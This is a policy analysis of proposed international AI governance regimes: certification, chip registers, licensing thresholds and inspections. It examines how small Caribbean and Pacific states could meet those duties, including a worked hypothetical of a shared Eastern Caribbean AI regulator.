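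The idea of certifying countries by their AI laws goes back to *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023), which proposed an International AI Organization modelled on the bodies that set standards for aviation, shipping and action against money laundering. The organization would certify governments and leave most supervision of companies to national regulators.

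To get a certificate, a country would need to have the international standards in its statutes and be able to enforce them reliably. Trager and colleagues expect the organisation to assess results, as FATF does for money laundering controls. Passing an act that nobody applies, like Saint Vincent's data protection act, would therefore not be enough.

The standards might require each country to license large AI models, the companies that train them, and large data centres. Developers would need a licence for any model trained with more than, for example, 10²⁴ operations (the individual calculations that a chip performs). Data centres would need one if they had more than about 1,000 specialised chips, and would have to turn away unlicensed customers, account for their chips, guard against theft and report customers who train the largest models. Trager and colleagues also want legislators to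 make companies liable for harm.

Trade restrictions would give the certificate its value. Members would ban imports of goods made with AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries chips, models or AI products. In the strictest version, a country would have to write these restrictions into its own law to be certified. Governments usually have to decide to punish a state that breaks an agreement, and they tend to leave that to each other. In this version, the restrictions would apply automatically, and governments would have to act together to lift them. Trager and colleagues admit that the arrangement might collapse if a few large markets left.

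A small state with no AI exports would lose little from other countries' import bans. It could lose much more from the export controls, because they might cut off its banks and hospitals from foreign AI products. The import ban would also be hard to apply. A customs officer in Grenada cannot tell where a company trained the AI that helped design a toy, and would have to rely on the exporter's paperwork.

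Trager and colleagues consider a national technical regulator infeasible for smaller or less developed states. They propose letting such a state ask the international organisation to monitor its companies, while the state remained responsible for penalties. This would pool the work globally and spare each government the cost of setting up a technical office, keeping it up to date and protecting its computers. They mention regional bodies only briefly, as a way for allied states to agree on stricter standards. They do not say whether a country could be certified based on a regional regulator's work.

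### The proposals of 2025 and 2026

A much stricter plan came in November 2025 from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants to halt work towards superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty led by the United States and China, with a technical body to coordinate the checks. They concede that the political will for it does not yet exist.

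The draft measures groups of chips against the H100, an AI chip designed by Nvidia. Each member would have to:

- ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, and report any above 10²² before they start, so that American and Chinese inspectors on site can approve or refuse them;
- keep every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s in a declared facility, send in a register of these clusters within 120 days, and update it at least every 90 days;
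- give 14 days' notice of any transfer of AI chips and wait for approval;
- "create or empower" a domestic agency that can penalise banned research, and report accidental discoveries that fall under the ban;
- protect whistleblowers from retaliation, treat contracts that silence them as void, and offer them asylum;
- let inspectors into a suspected site within 24 hours of a formal request.

The version of *Article IX* on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It* requires each party to "enact or amend legal statutes as necessary" to impose the penalties. MIRI's *Summary* (May 2026) also describes domestic measures as an obligation of the signatories.

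A state could join without any AI law, since these duties are not conditions of entry, but it could be in breach four months later. A state with no large clusters might submit an empty register, but it could not be sure the register was correct until it had the legal power to make companies report. Four months is very little time to pass a law granting that power and bring it into force.

Scher and colleagues do not mention regional bodies. Their word "domestic" suggests a national agency, but "empower" would let a government use an existing office. A shared regulator with powers under each member's own statute, like the Eastern Caribbean aviation authority, might also qualify. To be safe, small states would need the treaty to include a clause accepting regional bodies, as some other treaties do.

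Under the draft, only the members of the Executive Council, initially the United States and China, pay for the regular budget, which spares small states that expense. But each party must send a representative to the division that decides which research to restrict, and the draft does not provide for several states to share one.

It also requires national law to change very quickly. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could immediately lower the limit on training runs for 30 days, and the Executive Council could then make the change permanent. Parliaments have been far slower to adopt changes to the chemical weapons lists. A statute could refer to whatever limit is current, but, as with the Pacific crime laws, that would let outsiders decide what counts as a crime. The statute could instead set a fixed criminal offence and let the regulator suspend licences when the outside limit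 changes.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, whose members would agree not to use their most advanced chips for excessively risky training runs. The first phase would require only a register of chips and their transfers, which could begin with reports from six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Random audits and controls built into the chips would come later, and eventually the agreement would support monitoring by an AI agency.

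Five of the six companies are American and the sixth is Taiwanese, so a small state would have almost nothing to legislate for at first. That would change once resellers also had to report. None of the four phases depends on a regional body.

The political calls of 2026 are too general to show which laws each parliament would have to pass, and neither the 21-country call nor the Manchester Compact is a treaty. Mandatory testing and incident reporting would both normally need a law that binds companies.

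The thresholds matter a great deal to a small state. Many would have no data centre large enough to need a licence under Trager and colleagues' figure of 1,000 chips. Scher and colleagues' limit of 16 chips is low enough to cover three ordinary AI servers in one building, which a university or telephone company might own. A developer that reaches 10²⁴ operations would need a licence under one plan and would violate the other.

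### Eight functions, and who could carry them out

Taken together, the proposals involve eight functions. In the table, the right-hand column gives the closest existing arrangement, which is sometimes not very close.

| Function | What each state must enact | What a regional office could do | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offences and penalties | The crimes, the sentences and the powers of the police | Draft a common text and help prepare technical evidence | Pacific model law on organised crime: six acts, no reported cases |
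| Licences for large data centres and training runs | The duty to hold a licence, and the legal effect of any regional decision | Review applications, inspect sites and, if the states delegate the power, issue licences | Airline certificates from the Eastern Caribbean aviation authority |
| Register of advanced chips | A duty on owners and sellers to report, with fines for failing to | Keep one database and check it against exporters' records | The Pacific register of fishing vessels |
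| Export and transit control | A control list with legal force, and powers to stop and seize cargo | Update the list and identify goods from photographs and shipping papers | The Caribbean Control List, which had no legal force in any state |
| Incident reports | A duty on companies to report | Take reports at any hour, assess them and pass them on | Euratom, which passes on information from nuclear plants to the IAEA |
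| Inspectors' access and immunities | Rights of entry, warrants and protection from lawsuits | Supply technical escorts and arrange visits | PASO's treaty, which gives visiting inspectors the status of local officers |
| Protection of secrets | Penalties for leaks that also cover regional staff | Store data securely and vet the people who see it | The IAEA's confidentiality rules, which are global |
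| Whistleblower protection | A ban on retaliation, limits on secrecy clauses, and asylum | Run a confidential reporting line outside the country | EU whistleblower rules, which also cover its AI Act |

Every function needs some national law, but one act could cover all eight. But drafters would have few tested examples to copy. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) compares the rules for general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many kinds of task, in places with more resources than any small island. Of the 20 jurisdictions, 17 define it, but only the European Union and South Korea combine a definition with a numerical threshold. A licence that depends on the number of operations would therefore be new law almost everywhere, and a regional drafting team would save more work here than with chemical weapons, where the lack of a draft is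 rarely the problem.

Licensing and the chip register would be the easiest functions to share, because both involve technical work that does not have to happen in each capital. An engineer in Barbados can review an application from Dominica and phone the company with questions. Export control is harder to share because someone in the port has to open the crate, though a regional specialist could identify the chip from a photograph of the label.

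Whistleblowers on a small island might gain most from a regional office. In a small workforce it is easy to guess who complained. Reporting to an office in another country would make guessing harder and, like the Pacific's regional audits, avoid local conflicts of interest. Protecting whistleblowers from dismissal would still require a national law and a local court. Asylum also has to remain a national decision, and that decision would be difficult for a small government if the engineer seeking asylum had fled the United States or China.

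Scher and colleagues' draft requires governments to let inspectors in but gives the inspectors no immunity from prosecution or lawsuits. Unless national law makes an exception, an inspector who examines a company's servers against its will might break a local computer misuse law. Governments would also have to decide whether any immunity covers regional staff who accompany the inspectors. If it does, a company that loses valuable data through the staff's carelessness might have nobody to sue.

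### Why an agency would care about states with no AI industry

MIRI argues that superintelligence built anywhere would threaten every state, so its proposed treaty would have to cover every country. Trager and colleagues consider a wider range of harms, but they also worry about gaps in coverage, because AI products cross borders easily and country-by-country regulation would leave some places underregulated.

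Scher and colleagues' draft covers a case in which a company in one country hires an engineer in a second, who remotely operates chips in a third. If the company were registered in Vanuatu, the engineer lived in Fiji and the chips were in Palau, each government might see only part of a banned project and assume that another was responsible for it. The draft makes each state responsible for the part on its own territory, but each would need officials who could recognise that part, and somebody would have to put the evidence together. A Pacific regional office would be well placed to do that, but only if all three countries were in the region.

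AI computing power comes from very few places. According to Scher and colleagues, Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors. Only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes the machines needed to print these processors. Most development of the leading models takes place in the United States and China. But chips can be shipped or rented out online, and Trager and colleagues note that access to computing power is more dispersed than chip production.

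A site would not have to be large to break the rules. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would take about two years to perform 10²⁴ operations, slightly fewer than it took to train some models near the frontier in August 2025. At the same rate, 1,000 H100s would take about 12 days. They would cost roughly US$31 million at 2025 prices and draw perhaps one or two megawatts of electricity, which an island of 100,000 people could probably supply.

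An island is still an unlikely place for the largest projects, because electricity is often expensive, few engineers live nearby, and a huge data centre would be conspicuous. Scher and colleagues expect intelligence agencies to find sites with as few as 10,000 chips. They are unsure about 1,000, and think that finding clusters of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult. A secret site on an island would therefore have to be small, and a small cluster might be easier to hide in a large city.

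Re-exports may be the more serious risk. Under the draft, chip sales between members would normally be approved and sales to non-members refused. A smuggler would therefore want a reseller in a member state with weak customs controls. Three servers with eight H100s each, together worth about US$750,000, exceed the limit for an undeclared cluster. They could arrive in Saint Lucia with the right papers and leave for a non-member a week later, declared as "used office equipment". The requirement for 14 days' notice helps only if somebody checks that the servers are still there.

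Registering a company is an even cheaper way to use a state as a haven. Some small states already earn money by registering ships or companies that do their business elsewhere, and an AI developer could use such a company to own chips or employ researchers. The government would collect a fee and might know nothing about the business. Trager and colleagues' licence for AI companies would close this gap only if the company registry checked whether companies had one.

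Nobody can yet say how common such havens would be, because the rules they would help people evade do not exist. An agency could also make the problem worse by setting conditions that small states cannot meet. States left out would have no duty to report a data centre or stop a shipment, and they might lose little by being outside. Scher and colleagues' draft would keep chips from non-members but let them rent computing power in member states under supervision. A government that only wants AI services for its hospitals could get them without joining, unless members chose the harsher option of cutting off online access.

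A few small states might host AI sites with the great powers' approval. Scher and colleagues mention the possibility of moving important AI infrastructure to third countries, where it could be confiscated or destroyed if a member withdrew. A host country would need much more than a part-time regulator.

### National authorities or regional ones

An agency has good reasons to want an authority in every country. Trager and colleagues prefer domestic regulators partly because they can respond quickly when a company breaks the rules. Scher and colleagues would give a government 36 hours to acknowledge another member's concern and five days to explain. If the message has to pass through a regional office and then a ministry before it reaches the police, much of that time could be lost.

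But a small national authority may not be quick either. Keeping one person on duty around the clock takes about five staff, since a week has 168 hours and people take leave. Six separate offices would therefore need about 30 people. A regional office could do it with about five, provided that each capital had an official on call with the legal authority to order the police to a site. That official would not need to know anything about AI chips.

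Secrecy is a stronger argument for national inspection in countries with leading AI companies. An international inspector might learn how such a company trains its models, and that information could reach a rival. Trager and colleagues therefore leave inspection of these companies to their home governments. A small state that hosts none of them has fewer such secrets to protect. Trager and colleagues also suggest that countries with weak cybersecurity might hand monitoring to the international organisation.

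Whether a regional office would be safer than six national ones depends on how well it protects its data. Suppose, with invented figures, that each national office has a 5 per cent chance of a serious breach in a year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one breach among the six is then about 26 per cent. A regional office with the same security has only a 5 per cent chance, but a breach there exposes all six countries, so the average number of countries exposed each year is the same. Pooling improves security only if the governments spend some of the money they save on protecting the shared office.

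The third reason is that an agency needs to know whom to blame. Scher and colleagues' draft would allow sanctions against a state that breaks the rules and, as a last resort, cyberattacks or military strikes on its AI hardware. A dispute over whether a ministry or a regional office missed the warning signs would therefore be dangerous, so the treaty would need to name the responsible party in advance.

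Sharing a regulator also carries a risk for the states. An AI agency that certified a shared regulator could withdraw every member's certificate at once, as the United States did with the Eastern Caribbean's aviation rating, and members might then lose access to imported chips and AI products. To limit that risk, the agency could assess the regional office once and each country's laws, police and customs separately. A state that failed to pass its part of the legislation would then lose its certificate without affecting its neighbours.

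Under the alternative in Trager and colleagues' plan, the international organisation would do the monitoring itself. This would probably be cheaper than a regional office with its own engineers, but the organisation would then be judging a country partly on the work of the organisation's own inspectors. For a similar reason, ICAO advises against letting PASO investigate accidents. Small states might also prefer a regional office that answers to them over inspectors from a body that large states control. But a regional office would have to compete for AI specialists with companies that can pay far more, and a global organisation might find it easier to recruit them.

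An agency could test whether members achieve the results it wants without specifying what kind of office they must have. It could send an unannounced request on a Saturday night and see whether an authorised officer gives access to a data centre within 24 hours. It could also ship a marked server through a port to see whether customs notices it. Such tests would suit Trager and colleagues' proposed organisation, which would assess whether a country's system achieves defined outcomes. A government that had named an authority by letter but never staffed it would fail them.

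## How far Caribbean and Pacific cooperation on AI has gone

In July 2026 a group of Caribbean experts published recommendations on AI, and in September the leaders of the Pacific Islands Forum endorsed a set of principles. Neither created a common AI law, a shared inspectorate or a coordinator's post. Both regions focus mainly on how people and governments use AI made elsewhere, while the proposals for an AI agency mainly concern who may train advanced models and who holds the chips.

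### The Caribbean AI Task Force

The region's telecommunications ministers gave the Caribbean AI Task Force one year to recommend harmonised AI policies and organise a regional forum. It had 36 members (The UWI, 2026), including telecommunications regulators, academics, CARICOM officials and a vice president of IBM. The University of the West Indies (The UWI) hosted the forum in Trinidad with the Caribbean Telecommunications Union. There, the Task Force launched its *Final Report* (2026), in which it found that no CARICOM state had a binding national AI law.

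Of the ten other groups in the Task Force's comparison, only the European Union and the Council of Europe have binding rules on AI. The African Union has a strategy, and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations has a voluntary guide. The Task Force's description of CARICOM as the only regional bloc of comparable standing without a binding, collective instrument on AI is therefore an overstatement. The Pacific Islands Forum, probably CARICOM's closest counterpart, did not have even a common position until two months later.

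The Task Force wants CARICOM to write a regional framework based on UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI. All 193 UNESCO members adopted that text, so Caribbean governments would not have to negotiate the principles again. The framework would set minimum standards for transparency, for sorting AI systems by risk, and for the systems that governments buy. Each state could apply the standards according to its capacity.

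An existing regional body would oversee the framework, because the Task Force thinks policy lasts longest in institutions that outlive changes of government. The post of Resolution 1540 coordinator has no known holder today, which supports this view.

Elsewhere the Task Force suggests "shared regional oversight bodies", which would pool regulatory talent and assess risks that no state could afford to assess alone. It names three possible hosts: the Caribbean Telecommunications Union, the Caribbean Development Bank and IMPACS, CARICOM's security agency. None of them licenses companies, and the Task Force does not choose between them. It also does not say whether such a body would advise governments, inspect companies for them or make binding decisions. In aviation, PASO and the Eastern Caribbean Civil Aviation Authority (ECCAA) differ in this respect, but the Task Force does not discuss ECCAA.

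The Task Force deliberately left out a costed plan, arguing that the institutions that would carry it out should write it. That is reasonable for an advisory group with a one-year mandate, but the Task Force itself blames the failure of earlier AI commitments in the region on a lack of costings, owners, timetables and monitoring. Its recommendations are not yet the "time-bound, fundable and measurable" commitments that Nigel Cassimire of the Caribbean Telecommunications Union asked for at the launch, as The UWI reported.

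The Task Force did not deliver a model law either. Its stated objective was to make recommendations, and its report contains no draft bill. A drafter in Grenada who received the report would still need a ministry to decide what the law should cover and who should apply it.

CARICOM and the UN Development Programme (UNDP) may do some of this work through a regional AI programme due to run from 2026 to 2030. The Task Force says its interim report helped shape the programme, but gives no budget or list of activities. It gives more detail on an existing World Bank project on digital services in the Eastern Caribbean, worth US$94 million. Donors are evidently willing to pay for digital government in the region, but they might not pay for an AI regulator.

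### The Pacific principles

In June 2026 Papua New Guinea's acting technology minister, Peter Tsiamalili, met Australian officials to discuss principles on digital technology and AI that the two countries wanted the Forum to adopt. The principles' aims included responsible use of AI, accountability and value for money in digital projects, according to the PNG Government (2026). The region's technology ministers endorsed the principles in July, according to PINA's *Pacific AI principles endorsed* (2026). Foreign ministers backed them in August, and the Forum's leaders endorsed them in Palau in September.

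The Pacific Digital and Artificial Intelligence Technology Principles are the region's first collective position on AI. Ligaiula's account of the leaders' communiqué describes the principles' aims in general terms. AI should be "human-centred, inclusive and aligned with Pacific values" and should narrow inequalities. The leaders also want to protect Pacific languages and traditional knowledge, and to keep meaningful human oversight of AI systems.

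The principles are meant to guide a Pacific AI Governance Framework, which the leaders will consider in 2027. PINA reports that, under the foreign ministers' plan, officials will first test and adapt the principles. This is a sensible precaution, because Nauru based its organised crime act on an unfinished regional text and had to amend it four years later. But the framework may not be a model law, and leaders could endorse it without any parliament having to act.

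At the same meeting, the leaders approved terms of reference for a Renewable Energy Commissioner, who will work within the Pacific Community with an initial A$1.89 million from Australia, Devpolicy reports. AI has no equivalent regional coordinator with a host agency and a budget. But the leaders first agreed on the energy post in 2023, and three years later nobody had been appointed. If they agreed on an AI coordinator in 2027 and moved at the same pace, the post would get its terms of reference in 2030.

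Monitoring is another weak point. At their July meeting, the technology ministers were due to report their national progress under an earlier declaration on digital transformation and discuss better ways to measure it, according to PINA's *Pacific ICT Ministers focus on digital progress, AI and online safety* (2026). An AI framework could easily be added to that agenda. But ministers would be reporting on themselves, and Boister complained in 2005 that nobody checked whether officials applied the Forum's crime laws.

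Australia is also giving Standards Australia about A$420,000 to write toolkits on the safe and ethical use of AI, according to *Artificial Intelligence Toolkits for the Pacific* (Australian High Commission, Papua New Guinea, 2026). Divided equally among the 16 Forum members other than Australia and New Zealand, that would be about A$26,000 each, enough for guidance and perhaps some training but not for staff.

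### National policies

The Caribbean entries in this table come from the Task Force and describe early 2026. A UNESCO readiness assessment reviews how prepared a country's laws and institutions are for AI.

| State | National AI policy | Readiness assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Jamaica | Policy direction published in 2025; no adopted strategy confirmed | Completed |
| Trinidad and Tobago | Strategy in development; a ministry responsible for AI since 2025 | In progress |
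| Bahamas | Strategy in development | None reported |
| Guyana | Plans for a national cloud, but no AI strategy | None reported |
| Antigua and Barbuda | None | Completed |
| Ten other CARICOM members | None reported | None reported |
| Papua New Guinea | Draft framework for government use, announced for consultation in February 2026 | Not recorded |
| Fiji | Three civil service frameworks in preparation in November 2026 | Not recorded |

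The two Pacific policies apply to government. Papua New Guinea's draft covers AI adoption across the public sector, according to the PNG Ministry of Information and Communications Technology's *Release of Draft PNG Government Artificial Intelligence Adoption Framework for Public Consultation* (2026). Fiji is preparing a policy on AI in the civil service and separate frameworks for governance and officials' skills, according to Xinhua's *Fiji develops frameworks to guide responsible AI use in public service* (2026). A government can often impose such rules on its own staff and suppliers without an act of parliament, but it would normally need one to require a private data centre to get a licence.

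International rankings show a similar spread. The consultancy Oxford Insights publishes an index of governments' readiness for AI. In the 2025 edition, Jamaica ranked 93rd of 195 countries, up from 122nd a year earlier, and the other CARICOM members in the index ranked between 122nd and 189th. The Task Force links Jamaica's rise to its progress on policy. But Saint Kitts and Nevis scored higher than Jamaica in 2024 and ranked 77 places below it a year later. A government's abilities rarely change that much in one year, so much of the shift may come from how the index is compiled.

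An earlier edition, from 2023, gave every Caribbean country except the Dominican Republic zero for strategic vision. The Task Force calls this the weakness that leads to many others. However, the score depends on whether a government has published an AI strategy or something similar. A consultant could write one in a few months, and the country would still have nobody to enforce it.

### What the two regions want to regulate

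The Task Force's most specific proposals concern AI that governments buy. Suppliers would have to commit to basic transparency and let auditors examine their systems. Before a ministry could use a system, someone would have to check whether it worked equally well across Caribbean languages, dialects and social groups, because speech and language models perform worse on Caribbean English and Creoles than on the varieties they were trained on. The Task Force also wants governments to work together to detect and respond to fabricated news and videos.

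These proposals overlap a little with an AI agency's likely needs. A regional office that tested software for ministries would employ people who could also review a data centre's licence application. An office that investigated fake videos during an election might also take reports of other AI incidents. But the Task Force does not propose licences for developers, export controls on chips or access for international inspectors. Accounts of the Pacific leaders' and ministers' decisions do not mention any of these measures either.

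The Task Force's report discusses chips as something the region lacks. It recommends that regional institutions look into shared computing facilities spread across several countries, which would reduce dependence on foreign providers. Such facilities could bring the region within the scope of an AI treaty, since a useful facility could easily exceed the 16-chip limit in Scher and colleagues' draft.

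The Task Force also complains that Caribbean states are missing from international data on computing infrastructure, and wants them included so that investors and policymakers notice them. A chip register would help with this, and governments might find that a better reason to set one up than a distant treaty obligation. The Resolution 1540 programme similarly won support in the Caribbean by promising better port security.

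The regions' priorities make sense for countries with no advanced AI industry. Jamaica has about 60,000 jobs in call centres and other outsourced services, and many of them involve routine work that AI can change or replace. A minister with time for only one AI bill will probably use it to address jobs, fraud or fake videos rather than to license training runs, because nobody in the country is planning any.

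Australia, a Forum member with far more resources than the islands, has taken the largest step towards the kind of rules an AI agency might want. Its government plans mandatory national standards for large AI infrastructure and AI development, according to the Australian High Commission in Papua New Guinea. Pacific governments have often borrowed rules from larger neighbours, such as New Zealand's aviation rules. If Australia writes a workable law on data centres, the islands may be able to adapt it before their own region produces one.

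### Progress on the four forms of pooling

| Form | Caribbean | Pacific |
|---|---|---|
| Regional coordinator | A temporary Task Force; an existing body is to take over, but the report does not choose one | No post; ministers agreed to strengthen regional monitoring |
| Common text | A framework recommended, with no model law | Principles endorsed; framework due for consideration in 2027 |
| Shared staff | Suggested, without a budget or job descriptions | Guidance from Australia, with no shared inspectors |
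| Shared regulator | Possible under the proposed oversight bodies, but not spelled out | Not among the leaders' reported decisions |

The Pacific is slightly ahead politically, because its leaders have endorsed a text and set a date for the next one. The Caribbean has more detailed proposals, but they come from an advisory group. The next step in both regions would be a common text.

### Whether the region is the smallest workable scale

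Craig Ramlal, who chaired the Task Force, argues that each Caribbean country has too small a market, too few specialists and too little money to deal with AI alone. According to The UWI, he told the forum in July that the "minimum viable scale" is regional.

His case is strongest for testing. If six governments want to use the same company's chatbot, one laboratory can check how it handles Caribbean Creoles and share the results with all six. His case also holds up to a point for data protection, since few CARICOM members clearly have a working regulator of their own.

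The case for regional pooling is weaker for writing policy. Jamaica published its policy direction when CARICOM had no AI framework. Papua New Guinea announced its draft about six months before the Forum's leaders endorsed their principles, and Fiji is writing its frameworks while the regional one is still a year away. According to Xinhua, Fiji's frameworks follow its national digital strategy. If Papua New Guinea and Fiji, the two largest island states, settle their rules first, the region may have to fit its framework around theirs.

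Population explains only part of this unevenness. Haiti has more than 11 million people and no reported AI strategy, whereas Antigua and Barbuda, with about 100,000, has completed its readiness assessment. Jamaica and Trinidad and Tobago have had ministers or task forces working on AI. A regional body could do much more for a government that wants an AI policy but lacks the staff than for one whose ministers are not interested.

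A single region may be too small for some work. The Task Force wants Caribbean bodies to make agreements with the Pacific Islands Forum and others to share the cost of developing standards. This could save money, since both regions can use the same test method or definition of "high-risk AI". A smaller group with similar laws may be better suited to visiting a data centre or prosecuting its owner, because that work is local.

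The six ECCAA states are such a group, though none of them had a national AI strategy in early 2026.

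## A shared AI regulator for six small states, compared with the alternatives

The six states that share the Eastern Caribbean Civil Aviation Authority also have a common supreme court and central bank. If any group of small states could run a shared AI regulator, it is probably this one. The regulator described here is hypothetical, as are its budget and first case, and no government has proposed it.

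Suppose an AI agency certifies states, as Trager and colleagues propose. To be certified, a state must license any data centre with more than 1,000 advanced chips, keep a register of smaller clusters, control re-exports, and let the agency's inspectors into a site within 24 hours.

All six states except Saint Vincent recently set up a similar body for another purpose. These five sell citizenship to foreign investors, and in September 2025 they signed a treaty creating the Eastern Caribbean Citizenship by Investment Regulatory Authority (ECCIRA), which oversees the agents, property developers and background checkers in the trade. An AI regulator could borrow much of its legal text from the Eastern Caribbean Central Bank's *Agreement Establishing the Eastern Caribbean Citizenship by Investment Regulatory Authority* (2025), a July draft of the treaty, and from a matching act, the Parliament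 of Grenada's *Eastern Caribbean Citizenship by Investment Regulatory Authority Agreement Bill, 2025* (2025). The signed treaty has more articles than the draft, so some details may differ. ECCIRA is also too new to show whether the text works.

### The treaty, the six acts and the money

The founding treaty creates the regulator, a council of the six ministers responsible for AI, and a board. In ECCIRA's draft, each state nominates one director, as do the regional central bank, the Organisation of Eastern Caribbean States and IMPACS. Those directors nominate one more. Members of parliament cannot serve on the board. With six states, the same formula would give government nominees six of the ten seats.

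Each parliament then passes an act that gives the treaty the force of law and creates the offences. Under Grenada's bill, anyone who knowingly or recklessly misleads the authority, or obstructs its inspectors, faces a fine of up to US$100,000, a year in prison, or both. Staff and contractors who leak confidential information face up to US$150,000 and 18 months. For lesser breaches the authority can offer an administrative fine instead of prosecution, but it must refer apparent fraud to the national prosecutor. If the authority and the national citizenship office disagree about enforcement, the authority's decision prevails, but the prosecutor and the courts keep all their powers.

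The AI acts would need to change the maximum fine and add a power of entry. A fine of US$100,000 means little to a company whose chips cost more than US$100 million, so the maximum should depend on the value of the hardware or the company's turnover. None of the 32 clauses in Grenada's bill gives inspectors power to enter premises. Under the AI acts, a company would have to accept inspection at any hour as a condition of its licence. For an unlicensed site, a judge of the shared supreme court could issue a warrant by phone, and the national police would carry it out.

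A data centre would need both a safety licence from the AI regulator and the host government's approval on land, power and tax, so either body could stop the project. ECCIRA's draft similarly forbids a member to license an agent who lacks a certificate from the regional authority.

If the regulator refuses, the company has 28 days to appeal to a tribunal, as in ECCIRA's draft. Ministers appoint the tribunal under that draft, but for AI it would be safer for the chief justice of the shared court to appoint it, because a minister may already have promised the company a site. The Court of Appeal could then rule on points of law.

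The regulator sends the agency an updated register of chips and licences every 90 days, with copies to all six governments, and reports serious incidents immediately. Each state is still responsible to the agency for what happens on its territory, and must keep an official on call who can order the police to a site.

With ten staff, secure premises and travel, the regulator might cost US$1.6 million a year. If the states paid half of this in equal shares and half by population, a state with 50,000 of the group's 600,000 people would pay US$200,000, or US$4 per person. One with 180,000 people would pay about US$373,000, or roughly US$2 per person. None of the six would otherwise have hired AI inspectors, so pooling would not reduce their current spending.

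ECCIRA's draft lets a member leave on six months' notice. That is too short for a state with a working data centre, because somebody else has to take over supervising the centre. With 18 months' notice, the state could set up its own authority or arrange for the agency to step in. If it did neither, the data centre's licence would lapse.

### One data centre, from application to inspection

Suppose a foreign company wants to install 4,000 H100 chips in Dominica and rent them out online. The chips would cost about US$124 million at 2025 prices and draw perhaps four to eight megawatts. Together they could perform 10²⁴ operations, Trager and colleagues' licensing threshold for AI models, in about three days.

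The company applies to the regulator, which has 90 days to decide. The regulator's staff trace the company's owners through any shell companies, compare the chips' serial numbers with the exporter's records, and review how the company will identify its customers. Few of the staff will have assessed such a site before, so they ask the agency to lend an engineer. Meanwhile, Dominica's government negotiates over land and electricity.

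The regulator grants the licence on condition that the company turns away unlicensed developers, reports any large training run before it starts, keeps logs of what its customers do, and asks permission before it moves a chip. The company also pays an annual fee of US$200,000. The regulator notifies all six governments within two days, the deadline that ECCIRA's draft sets for changes to its own register. When the servers arrive, Dominican customs officers check the serial numbers against the licence, and a regional inspector visits before the company switches anything on.

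Annual visits would miss most violations, since a customer can finish a large run in three days. The regulator therefore has to rely on the company's logs and compare them with the electricity bill. If the site drew full power for three days but the logs list only small jobs, an inspector should go and ask why.

Eight months later, on a Saturday night, the agency asks for an inspection. Dominica's duty official authorises it, and a regional inspector enters the building with the agency's team on Sunday afternoon. They count 3,976 chips. The missing 24 are 0.6 per cent of the total, but they would fill three servers and exceed the 16-chip limit in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty.

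The company may have sent three faulty servers back to the manufacturer without asking. The regulator gives it two days to prove this and asks customs in all six states to look for the serial numbers. If the company has no proof, the regulator suspends the licence and passes the evidence to Dominica's prosecutor, who decides whether to charge anyone. Dominica's government has to explain the loss to the agency.

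### When a parliament delays or a government wants the investment

ECCIRA's draft treaty had to be ratified by all five members, although three could agree to apply it provisionally. The AI treaty would take effect once four of the six states had ratified it. If each parliament independently has an 80 per cent chance of acting on time, the chance that at least four do is 90 per cent, and the chance that all six do is 26 per cent. A state that had not passed its act would get no certificate, but the others would keep theirs.

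The same parliaments have moved quickly on some matching acts and very slowly on others. *Caribbean States to Enact CBI Regional Regulator in September*, in the trade publication IMI Daily, warned of delays if the five states did not ratify ECCIRA's treaty in September 2025. Most missed that date by only weeks. Dominica's parliament passed its act on 14 October (Office of the Prime Minister of Dominica, *Dominica Parliament Passes Bill*, 2025). Saint Kitts and Nevis followed three days later (SKNIS, 2025), and Grenada's lower house on 4 November. All five have now enacted the legislation, according to the Consulate General of St Kitts and Nevis in Toronto's *Fourth US-Caribbean Roundtable on Citizenship by Investment Hails Regional Efforts*. By contrast, consultation on ECTEL's common telecommunications bill began in 2009 (ECTEL, 2015), and the bill was still a draft ten years later.

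Money and outside pressure probably explain the difference. Citizenship sales earn these governments a great deal, and the European Union and the United States were pressing for stricter oversight. Nobody outside the region was pressing for the telecommunications bill. An AI act would probably pass quickly only if ministers expected to lose something without a certificate.

Under this design, the regulator still has no power in a state that stays out, and a company that dislikes the rules could build there instead. The other five states could refuse to send chips on to it, but only exporting countries could stop direct deliveries. Amendments would bring the problem back, because under ECCIRA's draft an amendment takes effect after three ratifications, but only for the states that have ratified it. Grenada's bill helps by letting the minister add treaty amendments by order, but regulations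 that create an offence or raise a penalty still need a vote in parliament.

Even with every act in place, the host government may press for approval. The data centre in the example is worth more than 75 times the regulator's annual budget, and Dominica's prime minister may have announced it already. But the government cannot issue the safety licence itself. Its minister and the director it nominated would have to leave the room when the case came up, and the other ministers could give the board only general policy directions, in writing and in public.

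These rules would have to be stricter than those in the models. Under ECCIRA's draft, the ministers' decisions on regulation bind the authority. Three ministers form a quorum and a majority of those present decides, so two votes can be enough. A minister with a personal or business interest has to withdraw, but wanting an investment for one's country does not count as such an interest. ECTEL's draft bill of 2019 would also have let each minister give the national commission written directions on policy.

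Ministers could still trade favours, because the other five approve the regulator's budget and may each hope for a data centre of their own one day. A rival government might also use its director to delay a project it had wanted for itself. Publishing the reasons for each decision would make both problems easier to notice, and the agency could review any licence that looked political.

### When dues stop or the agency suspends everyone

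The AI acts would copy two provisions from ECCIRA to keep contributions coming. Grenada's bill makes the country's contributions a charge on the treasury, as the aviation bill in Saint Kitts and Nevis does. The draft treaty requires a reserve of one year's expenses. If the states with 50,000 and 180,000 people both stopped paying, the AI regulator would lose about US$573,000 a year, which a full reserve would cover for almost three years. A state more than a year in arrears would lose its vote.

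But someone, most likely a donor, has to fill the reserve first. A legal charge on the treasury is also worth little when the treasury is empty, and one hurricane season can hit several of the six states at once. Fees would not make up the shortfall. When ECCIRA's revenue is too low, its draft treaty allows a surcharge of up to 10 per cent on regulatory fees. With Dominica's data centre as its only licensee, the AI regulator would raise US$20,000 from the same surcharge.

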